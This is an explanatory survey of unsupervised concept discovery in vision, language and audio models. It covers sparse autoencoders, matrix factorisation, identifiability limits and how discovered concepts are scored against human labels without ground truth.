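# Unsupervised concept discovery in vision, language and audio models, and how it is evaluated without ground truth

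## What concept discovery does and why it has no answer key

Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of methods for finding recurring patterns in a neural network's internal computations without specifying in advance which patterns to look for. In an image classifier, such a method might find one pattern that appears on wheels and another that appears on grass. In a language model, it might find a pattern for place names in Germany. The methods are part of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers developed them because training produces a very large table of numbers, with no documentation of what any of them stand for.

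### Activations and units of input

A network processes its input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The list of numbers a layer computes for one piece of input is an activation. An activation with $d$ entries is a vector, or point, in $d$-dimensional space. Concept discovery analyzes a large collection of these vectors, usually from a single layer the researcher picks, and leaves the network unchanged.

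What counts as "one piece of input" depends on the kind of data and on the researcher's choice, and a method can only find patterns at the scale of the pieces it receives. For images, the usual unit is a patch. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of VGG-16, an image classifier. From a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, one of its late layers computes a 7-by-7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, so a single picture yields 49 activations, each for its own (overlapping) square of the image. A researcher could also join the whole grid into one vector of 25,088 numbers, which would make the entire picture the unit.

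Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute an activation for every token at every layer. Some studies average the activations of a word's fragments to get one vector per word, and Yeh and colleagues used windows of ten consecutive words. The unit can also be a whole sentence. BERT, a language model from 2018, puts a special marker token at the start of each input, and classifiers built on BERT commonly treat that marker's activation as a summary of the sentence. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) clusters these markers alongside ordinary words, so a single concept may contain words, sentences or both. Audio models mostly work on frames, which are short slices of a recording, and averaging the frames' activations gives one vector for the clip. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138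 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that comparisons have to suit the unit, whether that is an acoustic frame, a visual embedding or a text token.

### How a direction can stand for a concept

Each of the $d$ numbers is called a "neuron", and some neurons respond to only one thing. Image classifiers, for instance, contain neurons that respond to curves. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, and that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

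So researchers look for directions instead, where a direction is a particular mixture of neurons. On this picture an activation is a sum

$$a = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

in which each $w_i$ is the direction for one concept and $x_i$ is the strength with which that concept is present. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. To read off how strongly a concept is present, one takes the inner product of the activation with the concept's direction.

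This is the linear representation hypothesis, and people still argue about how widely it holds. Some methods in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues model a concept as a whole subspace or a curved surface. The hypothesis is also mildly circular, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, because whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the concepts to be.

### Starting from labels, starting from activations

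*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) showed how to find a direction in a network's activations for a concept the researcher has already chosen, such as "striped". The researcher passes pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The "concept activation vector" is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. Thirty images from a search engine were enough for some concepts. To test whether stripes matter to the prediction "zebra", the researcher shifts the activation of each zebra picture slightly along the vector and counts how often the zebra score rises.

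Kim and colleagues point out that this procedure returns a "concept" vector even for a random set of pictures. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only concepts whose scores consistently differed from chance.

The larger limitation is that somebody has to think of "striped" and collect the examples. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that such a method can only test concepts people have already identified, and people may not think of the right ones.

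Unsupervised concept discovery first finds concepts in a model's activations, then names them. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) followed both steps in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They took 250,000 sentences of news text, discarded very common words and words that occurred only once, and collected BERT's activations for the remaining 210,000 or so word occurrences. They then clustered each layer's vectors into 1,000 groups by repeatedly merging the two groups that added the least spread when combined. Three annotators read the words from 279 of the final layer's groups in their original sentences and said whether each group made sense and what to call it.

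They judged 243 of the 279 meaningful (87%) and ended up with 174 labels. Some are groups that few people would have thought to test for. BERT's activations separate decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money. Another group combines "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", even where nothing in the sentence indicates a woman.

Most discovery methods collect activations, break them into patterns, look at the inputs on which each pattern is strongest, and name the pattern. Naming is the least settled step. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to do it: word clouds, highlighted examples, human annotators, and the closest entry in a bank of ready-made labels. It also lists the option that has become the most popular in work on language models, which is to have another language model read the top examples and propose a description.

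### One factorisation under different constraints

The step in the middle, breaking activations into patterns, looks different in every method. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods nonetheless solve one problem under different restrictions. Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Then look for two smaller or simpler matrices whose product comes close to it:

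$$X \approx ZD, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert X - ZD \rVert_F^2,$$

where the quantity on the right is the sum of squared differences over all entries. $D$ is the dictionary. It has $m$ rows, one per discovered concept, and each row is a direction in activation space. $Z$ holds the codes, with one row for each unit of input, giving the amount of each concept needed to rebuild that unit's activation.

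| Method | What $Z$ must satisfy | What $D$ must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | No restriction; the best rows turn out to be the cluster centres |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | No restriction | Rows have length one and stand at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative entries | No negative entries |
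| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes it from $X$; each row has few non-zero entries | No such restriction; usually far more rows than $d$ |

An image patch's activation might be three parts "striped" and one part "grassy". K-means has to assign the patch to a single centre, so it either loses the grass or needs a separate cluster for striped things on grass. NMF can return the amounts 3 and 1 if the activations have no negative entries, which is true after the common ReLU step that sets negative numbers to zero. Because NMF's concepts can't cancel each other out, they tend to behave like parts that add up to a whole.

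PCA gives the closest reconstruction possible for a given $m$, but it spreads every activation over all the concepts at once and allows negative amounts, which are hard to read. It also picks directions by how much the data varies along them. As Fel and colleagues observe, if every picture in the "dog" class contains a dog's head, the head contributes nothing to the variation and PCA may pass over it. (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe the codes in all these methods as non-negative. That holds for k-means, NMF and SAEs, but not for PCA.)

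The 2023 comparison measured this trade-off on the last layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, averaging over ten classes of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). The relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, but 95% of the entries in the k-means codes were zero, compared with 44% for NMF and none for PCA. Which method is best depends on how much accuracy one will give up for codes that a person can read, and the factorisation itself cannot settle that.

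$Z$ records the amount of each concept in whichever unit is chosen. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes ICE, a method that applies NMF to every position in the grid of every image. Each concept then has an amount at each position, and a researcher can overlay these amounts on the image as a map.

### Sparse autoencoders

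SAEs now dominate the field, at least for language models. An SAE is a small network that takes in one activation $x$ and tries to output the same activation, after passing it through a wide layer in which almost everything is zero. In the basic version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are

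$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder multiplies the shifted activation by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one latent, and each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction (these columns are the rows of $D$). Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

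$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Neither term in the loss uses labels. The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher sets $\lambda$ to choose how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for this sparsity.

The $\lambda$ term penalises how strong a latent is as well as whether it is on, so it also weakens latents that should be on. Most of the well-known variants try to fix this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK sets one limit for a whole batch of inputs, which lets complicated inputs use more latents than simple ones. Gated SAEs compute which latents are on separately from how strong they are, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a latent stays off. Nested SAEs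 organise the dictionary at several scales. Transcoders have a different task, which is to predict the output of one network component from its input instead of reconstructing an activation.

Training can also leave most of the dictionary unused. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures up to 90% of latents "die", meaning they stop responding to anything. With their fixes, 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents, which they trained on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they can be trained at this scale. The clustering that Dalvi and colleagues ran on BERT, by contrast, needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, and the requirement grows with the square of the number of vectors.

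The usual reason for using a dictionary with many more directions than the activation has dimensions is superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. The overlap causes interference, because when one concept is present, its neighbours appear faintly present too. If most concepts are absent most of the time, interference is rare, and the benefit of storing more concepts outweighs it. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as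 a pentagon. An SAE is an attempt to separate such overlapping concepts. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is unclear how much of what they found in small networks carries over to large ones.

### From image segments to language models

The field began with images. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail. It enlarges every segment to full image size, passes it through the classifier, and groups the resulting activations with k-means. After discarding outliers, it ranks the clusters by their effect on the prediction, using the nudging test from 2017. The top-ranked concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. When 30 people were asked to find the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts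 and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. An isolated, stretched segment is an unusual input for a classifier, and Fel and colleagues note that it may bias the result.

Yeh and colleagues released a preprint in the same year describing a method that also covered text. It learns concept directions from which one can recover the classifier's predictions, while keeping each direction close to a set of similar input pieces and away from the other directions. A separate score, ConceptSHAP, measures how much each concept contributes to that recovery. On film reviews, the method returned four concepts, two made up mostly of complaints ("worst", "awful") and two mostly of favourable phrases. The method used the reviews' labels but had no labels for the concepts, so Yeh and colleagues describe it as indirect supervision.

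The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) sorted the prominent methods into clustering and matrix factorisation. By that year, Dalvi and colleagues had also applied clustering to BERT. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular the year after. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stressed that the approach needs only unlabelled activations, and linked it to an "ambitious dream" of a complete list of a model's features, which might one day help guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone. Researchers then applied SAEs to images. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of four large vision models more accurately than older methods did at the same sparsity. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues also includes work on speech.

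### The missing answer key

Checking an ordinary classifier is easy in principle, because researchers can run it on held-back labelled pictures and count the mistakes. They can test supervised concepts in a similar way. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, a concept is a function $c$ that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. Researchers who specify $c$ in advance can test on fresh examples whether the value computed from the activations agrees with $c(x)$. In unsupervised discovery, they have no $c$ specified in advance. Nobody has a list of the concepts inside BERT or GPT-4, and the purpose of discovery is to produce one.

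All that the method has to aim at is the activations themselves, and these do not settle the matter. For any invertible $m$-by-$m$ matrix $R$,

$$ZD = (ZR)(R^{-1}D),$$

so every factorisation comes with infinitely many others that rebuild $X$ exactly as well from different directions. The constraints in the table cut this freedom down, but they encode what researchers expect concepts to be like (few at a time, additive, and so on) and were not read off from any network. They also leave plenty of slack. Rocchi and colleagues describe how small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting values give SAEs with very different dictionaries and similar reconstruction error. Fel, Lubana and colleagues changed nothing except the random seed and, after pairing up two dictionaries as favourably as possible, found an average cosine similarity of around 0.5 for one SAE on a vision model, where 1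 would mean identical directions. They read this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts surviving and half being new. The same average would come out if every concept had a loose counterpart and none had an exact one, but neither reading suggests that either run found *the* list.

A low loss does not prove that concept discovery has succeeded. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could give practically every activation its own latent. Its reconstruction and sparsity would be perfect, but its dictionary would be useless.

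Every benchmark therefore substitutes something for the missing list. The most common substitute is a proxy label, an annotation that people made for some other purpose. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no labelling tasks, including sentiment and language identification, because they reasoned that a good SAE should have a latent for each. They concede that this "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". Rocchi and colleagues use directions learned from human-labelled concepts as a partial reference and state that these are not ground truth. Other substitutes are annotators' opinions, measures that need no labels, and artificial data in which the researcher planted every feature. Even planted features are an imperfect answer key, because they list what is in the data and a model may not represent all of it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes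 toy networks that represent some of their input features and leave others with a direction of length zero or close to it.

This makes failures hard to interpret. If no discovered concept matches "sentiment", the discovery method may have missed it, the network may never have represented it in that layer, or the network may have grouped things differently from the annotators. Dalvi and colleagues' clusters suggest that this last possibility is common. They compared all 1,000 final-layer clusters with ten existing schemes, counting a match when 90% of a cluster's words shared a tag. Parts of speech did best, matching 30%. Annotators had found a sensible reading for 87% of the clusters they examined, though what should count as "meaningful" is disputed. A score based on part-of-speech tags would therefore have rejected well over half of the clusters that people could name. Dalvi and colleagues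 allow that the 13% that annotators could not interpret may reflect relations between words that BERT learned but humans cannot comprehend.

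## What it can mean for a discovered concept to be meaningful

Researchers call a discovered concept "meaningful" for at least five different reasons, and they often don't say which one they have in mind. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, define concepts as entities that humans understand and that bear directly on a model's prediction. A concept can meet one of these requirements without the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in the word "feature". In research on the internals of language models, a feature is a part of the model that a researcher can intervene on. In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover the factors that generated the observed data.

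| Sense | A discovered concept passes if | The answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Label match | it picks out the same inputs as a category people already use | the set of labels |
| Recognition | people who see its examples can tell what belongs and what doesn't | the viewers, and what they compare it with |
| Use | the model relies on it in computing its output | the model |
| Real factor | it tracks something that varies in the world and helped produce the data | how the data came about |
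| Repeatability | another run of the same method finds it again | the method |

Label match needs a rule for how much agreement is enough, such as the 90% that Dalvi and colleagues required. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) instead scored agreement on a continuous scale in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. They defined the purity of a cluster of images as $1 - H/\log K$, where $H$ is the entropy of the cluster's labels (a measure of how mixed they are) and $K$ is the number of possible labels. Purity is 1 if all the images share a label and 0 if every label is equally common.

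Laina and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a cluster from examples. Each participant saw ten images from the cluster and two new ones, and had to pick the new image that belonged. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants don't have to name anything, so the test also works for groups that are easy to see but hard to describe. In a second version, a short written description replaced the ten images.

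Looking at concepts one at a time can hide the fact that a model uses them. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that receives $m$ fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model needs every flip to determine the output, but each flip looks useless on its own because even someone who knows $m-1$ of them can only guess the output.

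*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) gives a person's age and an object's pose as examples of real factors. For repeatability, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires two independently trained SAEs to learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from differences in the order and signs of the concepts.

### Passing one test and failing another

People can recognize what a cluster's images have in common even when the cluster matches existing labels badly. Laina and colleagues grouped ImageNet's photographs into 3,000 clusters, using two networks that had learned from images without labels. For clusters with a purity between 0.4 and 0.5, which match ImageNet's categories badly, participants chose the right image 94% of the time for both networks, compared with 99% for ImageNet's own classes. One network had separate clusters for beach volleyball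 and indoor volleyball, where ImageNet has only "volleyball".

Accuracy depended on where the wrong image came from. In the 94% result, it came from anywhere else in the collection. When it came from the most similar other cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, depending on the network and the purity. So people could see a cluster's theme but often couldn't tell the cluster from a similar one. Laina and colleagues suspect that 3,000 clusters divide the data too finely.

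A concept can also be repeatable without being interpretable. PCA gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, unless some directions explain equal variance, but *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that PCA's factors often have no clear interpretation.

A concept can also match a label without the model using it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar describe an experiment on pictures of objects, such as cabs and cucumbers, with a caption printed at the bottom. The experimenters added noise to the pictures or the captions to get some classifiers that relied only on the object and others that relied only on the caption. A classifier that relied only on the object might still have a direction in its activations that matches the caption labels perfectly but has no effect on the output.

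### Faces, skiers and "person"

*SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022), like ACE, clusters the activations of image segments, but it takes the activations from a network trained on ImageNet's pictures without the labels. A second network then learns to predict each pixel's cluster from the whole photograph, which corrects errors such as grouping a piece of wall with sky. On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for nearly every pixel, one cluster contained human faces and another contained skiers. Both have the label "person" in the dataset, so one can read the split as a mistake or as a discovery. Huang and colleagues count it in the method's favour, because faces and whole bodies look very different and the method is free of the labellers' bias.

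Whether the split lowers the score depends on the matching rule. Huang and colleagues give each cluster the label that covers the most pixels in it, so both clusters can be "person". Some earlier studies paired clusters with labels one to one, so only one of the two could be "person" and the other had to take a label that didn't fit. Huang and colleagues reject one-to-one pairing because it can give a cluster a label that isn't the most common one inside it. That objection is fair, but their own rule doesn't directly penalize a method for breaking "person" into ten clusters.

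Splitting a category across several clusters is penalised indirectly, because the number of clusters was fixed at 27 to match the number of categories. If two clusters go to people, at least one other category gets none. SegDiscover labelled 57% of pixels correctly, but the overlap between prediction and label, averaged over categories, was only 14%. This suggests that it largely missed many of the rarer categories.

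The split between "face" and "skier" is an error if the goal is to recover COCO's categories, but a finding if the goal is to learn how the network arranges images. It is a weaker finding than Huang and colleagues claim. A clustering puts each segment in exactly one group, so "person" could not have appeared alongside "face" and "skier" even if the network represents all three. Using fewer clusters might have joined the two. The split may also come partly from how the images were segmented, since a face in a close-up can be a segment by itself, while a distant skier may be small enough for the whole body to form one. The clusters can still be meaningful, and they would almost certainly pass a recognition test, but they don't show that the network has no concept of a person.

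### Unrelated things and unnameable ones

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes a latent that fires on two unrelated things, found in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The latent responds to islands and beaches in the web text used to train the SAE, and to nested indentation in computer code.

On web text, this latent could match a label like "coast" very well, and people would easily recognise it. It fails on both counts when code is added to the test. The network might use one direction for both things, which superposition would allow, or the SAE might fit code badly. Dorrell's results point towards the second explanation. He derived conditions that the latents of a well-trained SAE should satisfy, and found no pair of latents that broke them on the training text or English Wikipedia, but a number that did on French, German and code. Under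 either explanation, whether a latent is monosemantic depends on the text used to test it. Words that seem unrelated can also have something in common. The BERT cluster that joined "Granny" to "housekeeper" looks like a mixture of family and jobs, but it is about women.

In the reverse case, the model depends on a pattern that people cannot readily name. Suppose the coin-flip model first computes whether the first ten flips contain an odd number of ones, and the rest of its computation depends on the result. A person looking at the inputs that activate this pattern would see strings of zeros and ones with nothing obvious in common. The pattern would fail on recognition and label match, and it might fail on repeatability because another network could group the flips differently. With no change to the network, a viewer who thought of odd and even counts could name the pattern immediately.

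There is little evidence for such patterns in real networks. The closest example in Laina and colleagues' data is a group of low-purity clusters from one of the two networks. Participants were right 90% of the time after seeing examples but 78% of the time after reading a description, so the examples conveyed something that the descriptions left out. For the other network, participants did better with a description (84%) than with examples (72%), because "low quality photo" explains a cluster better than ten blurry pictures do. Laina and colleagues did not test whether either network uses these groupings.

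### Why the activations cannot settle it

It would be convenient if the data decided which concepts were the real ones. There is a short argument that they can't:

1. A discovery method receives only observations, which here means a table of activations.
2. Two accounts of where the observations came from can predict exactly the same observations and still disagree about the concepts behind them.
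3. More data of the same kind will not separate two such accounts.
4. So if a method returns one account and not the other, the reason lies in the method's assumptions and not in the data.

Premise 2 needs proof, and *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) supplies one. A representation is "disentangled" if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its entries. Let $z$ be a list of two or more independent factors with a probability density. The paper proves that there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. If the world produces observations as $x = g(z)$, the scrambled factors $\hat z = f(z)$ would produce identical observations through $x = g(f^{-1}(\hat z))$.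 A method that recovers $z$ perfectly has therefore failed completely if the real factors were $\hat z$.

The simplest case has two factors, say size and brightness, each with an independent standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the data is a round cloud. Rotate it by 45 degrees and the new coordinates are

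$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If size and brightness are independent standard normal variables, then their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are too. A scatter plot of the data has the same distribution in either pair of axes, so it can't show whether the axes should be "size" and "brightness" or "size plus brightness" and "brightness minus size".

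The theorem also applies to clouds that aren't round. If both factors are uniform, the cloud is a square, and rotating it produces a visible diamond. But one can stretch each axis until the square becomes a round Gaussian cloud, rotate that, and undo the stretching. The result is the original square with its factors thoroughly mixed. Limiting $g$ does help. Locatello and colleagues point to independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, which can recover independent non-Gaussian factors if the mixing is linear but generally can't when nonlinear mixing is allowed.

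They leave open the possibility that the task can be done, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. This requires assumptions about the model, so that it settles on a particular solution, and assumptions about the data, so that this solution is the true one. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven artificial or simplified image collections whose factors were known. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of its main setting brought this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

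### When sparsity gives a unique answer

Concept discovery on activations usually assumes linearity, which still leaves the freedom to replace $ZD$ with $(ZR)(R^{-1}D)$. The standard reply is that sparsity rules out nearly every $R$. Take two image patches, one with 3 units of "striped" and the other with 2 units of "grassy", and let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad ZR \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.12 & 2.12 \\ -1.41 & 1.41 \end{pmatrix}.$$

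Together with the rotated dictionary, the new codes rebuild both patches exactly, but they have no zeros, one entry is negative, and the sum of their absolute values has risen from 5 to about 7.1. K-means and NMF forbid such codes, and an SAE's sparsity penalty is higher for them. Reordering or rescaling the concepts always remains possible, but these changes are harmless. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a decomposition "essentially unique" when all alternatives differ from it only in these ways.

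However, sparsity can separate two concepts only if they sometimes appear apart. If every patch in the collection had 2 units of "striped" and 2 of "grassy", the same rotation would turn the code $(2, 2)$ into $(0,\ 2.83)$, and the sparsest description would be a single concept, "striped grass".

Suppose the dictionary is known and each activation combines at most $k$ of its directions. The codes are unique if no set of $2k$ directions is linearly dependent. This requirement is known as the spark condition, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies it to SAEs. It guarantees uniqueness because if two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out.

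When the dictionary is unknown as well, the method also needs enough varied data. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that, given enough random samples of data built from sparse codes, the factorisation is typically unique up to order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends this to noisy data, where the factorisation is unique up to an error that depends on the noise.

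Real dictionaries have thousands of directions, and nobody can check every combination. Nelson and colleagues therefore consider only combinations that occur in the data. They ask that for these combinations the length of $Dz$ (in their notation, the rebuilt activation) stay close to the length of the code $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

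When $\delta$ is small, concepts that occur together point in clearly different directions. If the SAE also reconstructs the activations well, and concepts occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, two runs must produce nearly the same dictionary and codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that the dictionary alone doesn't always determine the codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different concepts for the same input.

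These results only partly answer the non-identifiability argument. They show that the method will find a fixed dictionary if sparse combinations of its elements produced the activations, but whether a network's activations arise this way is in doubt. Locatello and colleagues called for assumptions about both the model and the data, and the sparsity penalty supplies only the first. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that, even when the data fit this description, the best SAE is guaranteed to recover the true features if they are extremely sparse, but not in general.

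Nelson and colleagues defend repeatability as a "bare minimum" when there is no list of true concepts to check against. They argue that if two runs reveal two different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. This is persuasive when the runs make rival claims at the same level of detail, but less so when one finds "dog" and another finds the separate breeds, since they could both be accurate. Repeatability also proves little by itself, because a biased method will make the same mistake every time.

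### The dispute over canonical units

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find the correct dictionary of features, not just a readable one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trace this hope to a 2023 conjecture that a large enough SAE might identify a network's "true features". They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that small SAEs are incomplete and that large ones are not atomic.

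Feature splitting was already a familiar reason for doubt. It occurs when a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. If splitting were the only difference, a large SAE would just be a more detailed version of a small one.

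To test whether larger SAEs capture information that smaller ones miss, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE one at a time into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent has duplicated information that was already there. They did this with eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Google's Gemma 2 2B. A latent's similarity in direction to its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE predicted the outcome fairly well, so they used a similarity threshold to classify the rest. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs therefore leave out some information rather than just representing it more coarsely.

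Some of the other latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger one had fused them. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why this might happen. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each at strength 1, they add 2 to the penalty. A single "blue square" direction of length one reconstructs the same vector at strength $\sqrt 2$, which adds only about 1.41.

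They then tried to split fused latents into their parts with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Theirs described 49,152 latents with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

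That last result is stronger evidence than the Einstein example, because an SAE will find some way to break up almost any collection of directions. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the pieces leave out a good deal of each latent. The decomposition also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes with the pieces, and the model may well use "Einstein" as a unit. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

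Dorrell's theory gives a partial answer. He proves that a dictionary which minimises the standard loss cannot keep separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", because a labrador is always a dog and the loss would penalise both activations on a photograph of one. The dictionary instead learns categories that exclude one another, such as "labrador" and "any other dog". The same penalty produces feature absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because "short" has its own latent. With enough latents, splitting can continue until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent.

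Dorrell's proof supports Leask and colleagues' claim that no SAE width will yield the canonical dictionary. But the loss function produces splitting from any data with broad and narrow categories, so splitting is poor evidence that the *network* lacks stable units or hierarchies. The proof covers an idealised SAE with the basic penalty. Other variants may behave differently, although a TopK SAE also frees one of its $k$ active latents when it fuses two concepts into one.

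If the loss causes the problem, researchers can try to change it. One example is the Matryoshka SAE, presented in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, explains that a Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size at once. This encourages the small inner dictionary to learn general concepts and leaves specialised ones to the outer dictionaries, so "dog" is more likely to remain a separate concept alongside "labrador". The researcher still has to choose the sizes. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. "Base64" may then match one latent in a small dictionary and be spread over three in a large one, even though the underlying network is the same.

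## How discovered concepts are scored against human labels

Despite these doubts, most researchers judge a dictionary by checking how well its concepts reproduce proxy labels. For an SAE, the check has five steps:

1. Turn each latent's activation into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold.
2. If the label belongs to a whole sentence, image or clip, pool the values from its tokens, patches or frames into one.
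3. Compare every latent with every label.
4. For each label, keep the latent that matches best.
5. Score that latent again on data that played no part in choosing it, and average the results over all labels.

Clusters go through the same steps but need no threshold, because each unit of input is either in a cluster or not.

### Thresholds, pooling and held-out data

The choice of activation threshold can cap the score. *Network Dissection* (2017), an early study that matched individual neurons in image classifiers to labelled regions of pictures, counted a neuron as active only at its strongest 0.5% of positions across the dataset. If a label covers 10% of all pixels, the neuron's active positions can cover at most a twentieth of the labelled area, however well the neuron tracks the concept. That may partly explain why the study accepted a neuron as a "detector" at an overlap of only 0.04.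 *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, although *Network Dissection* reports that its qualitative results did not depend on it.

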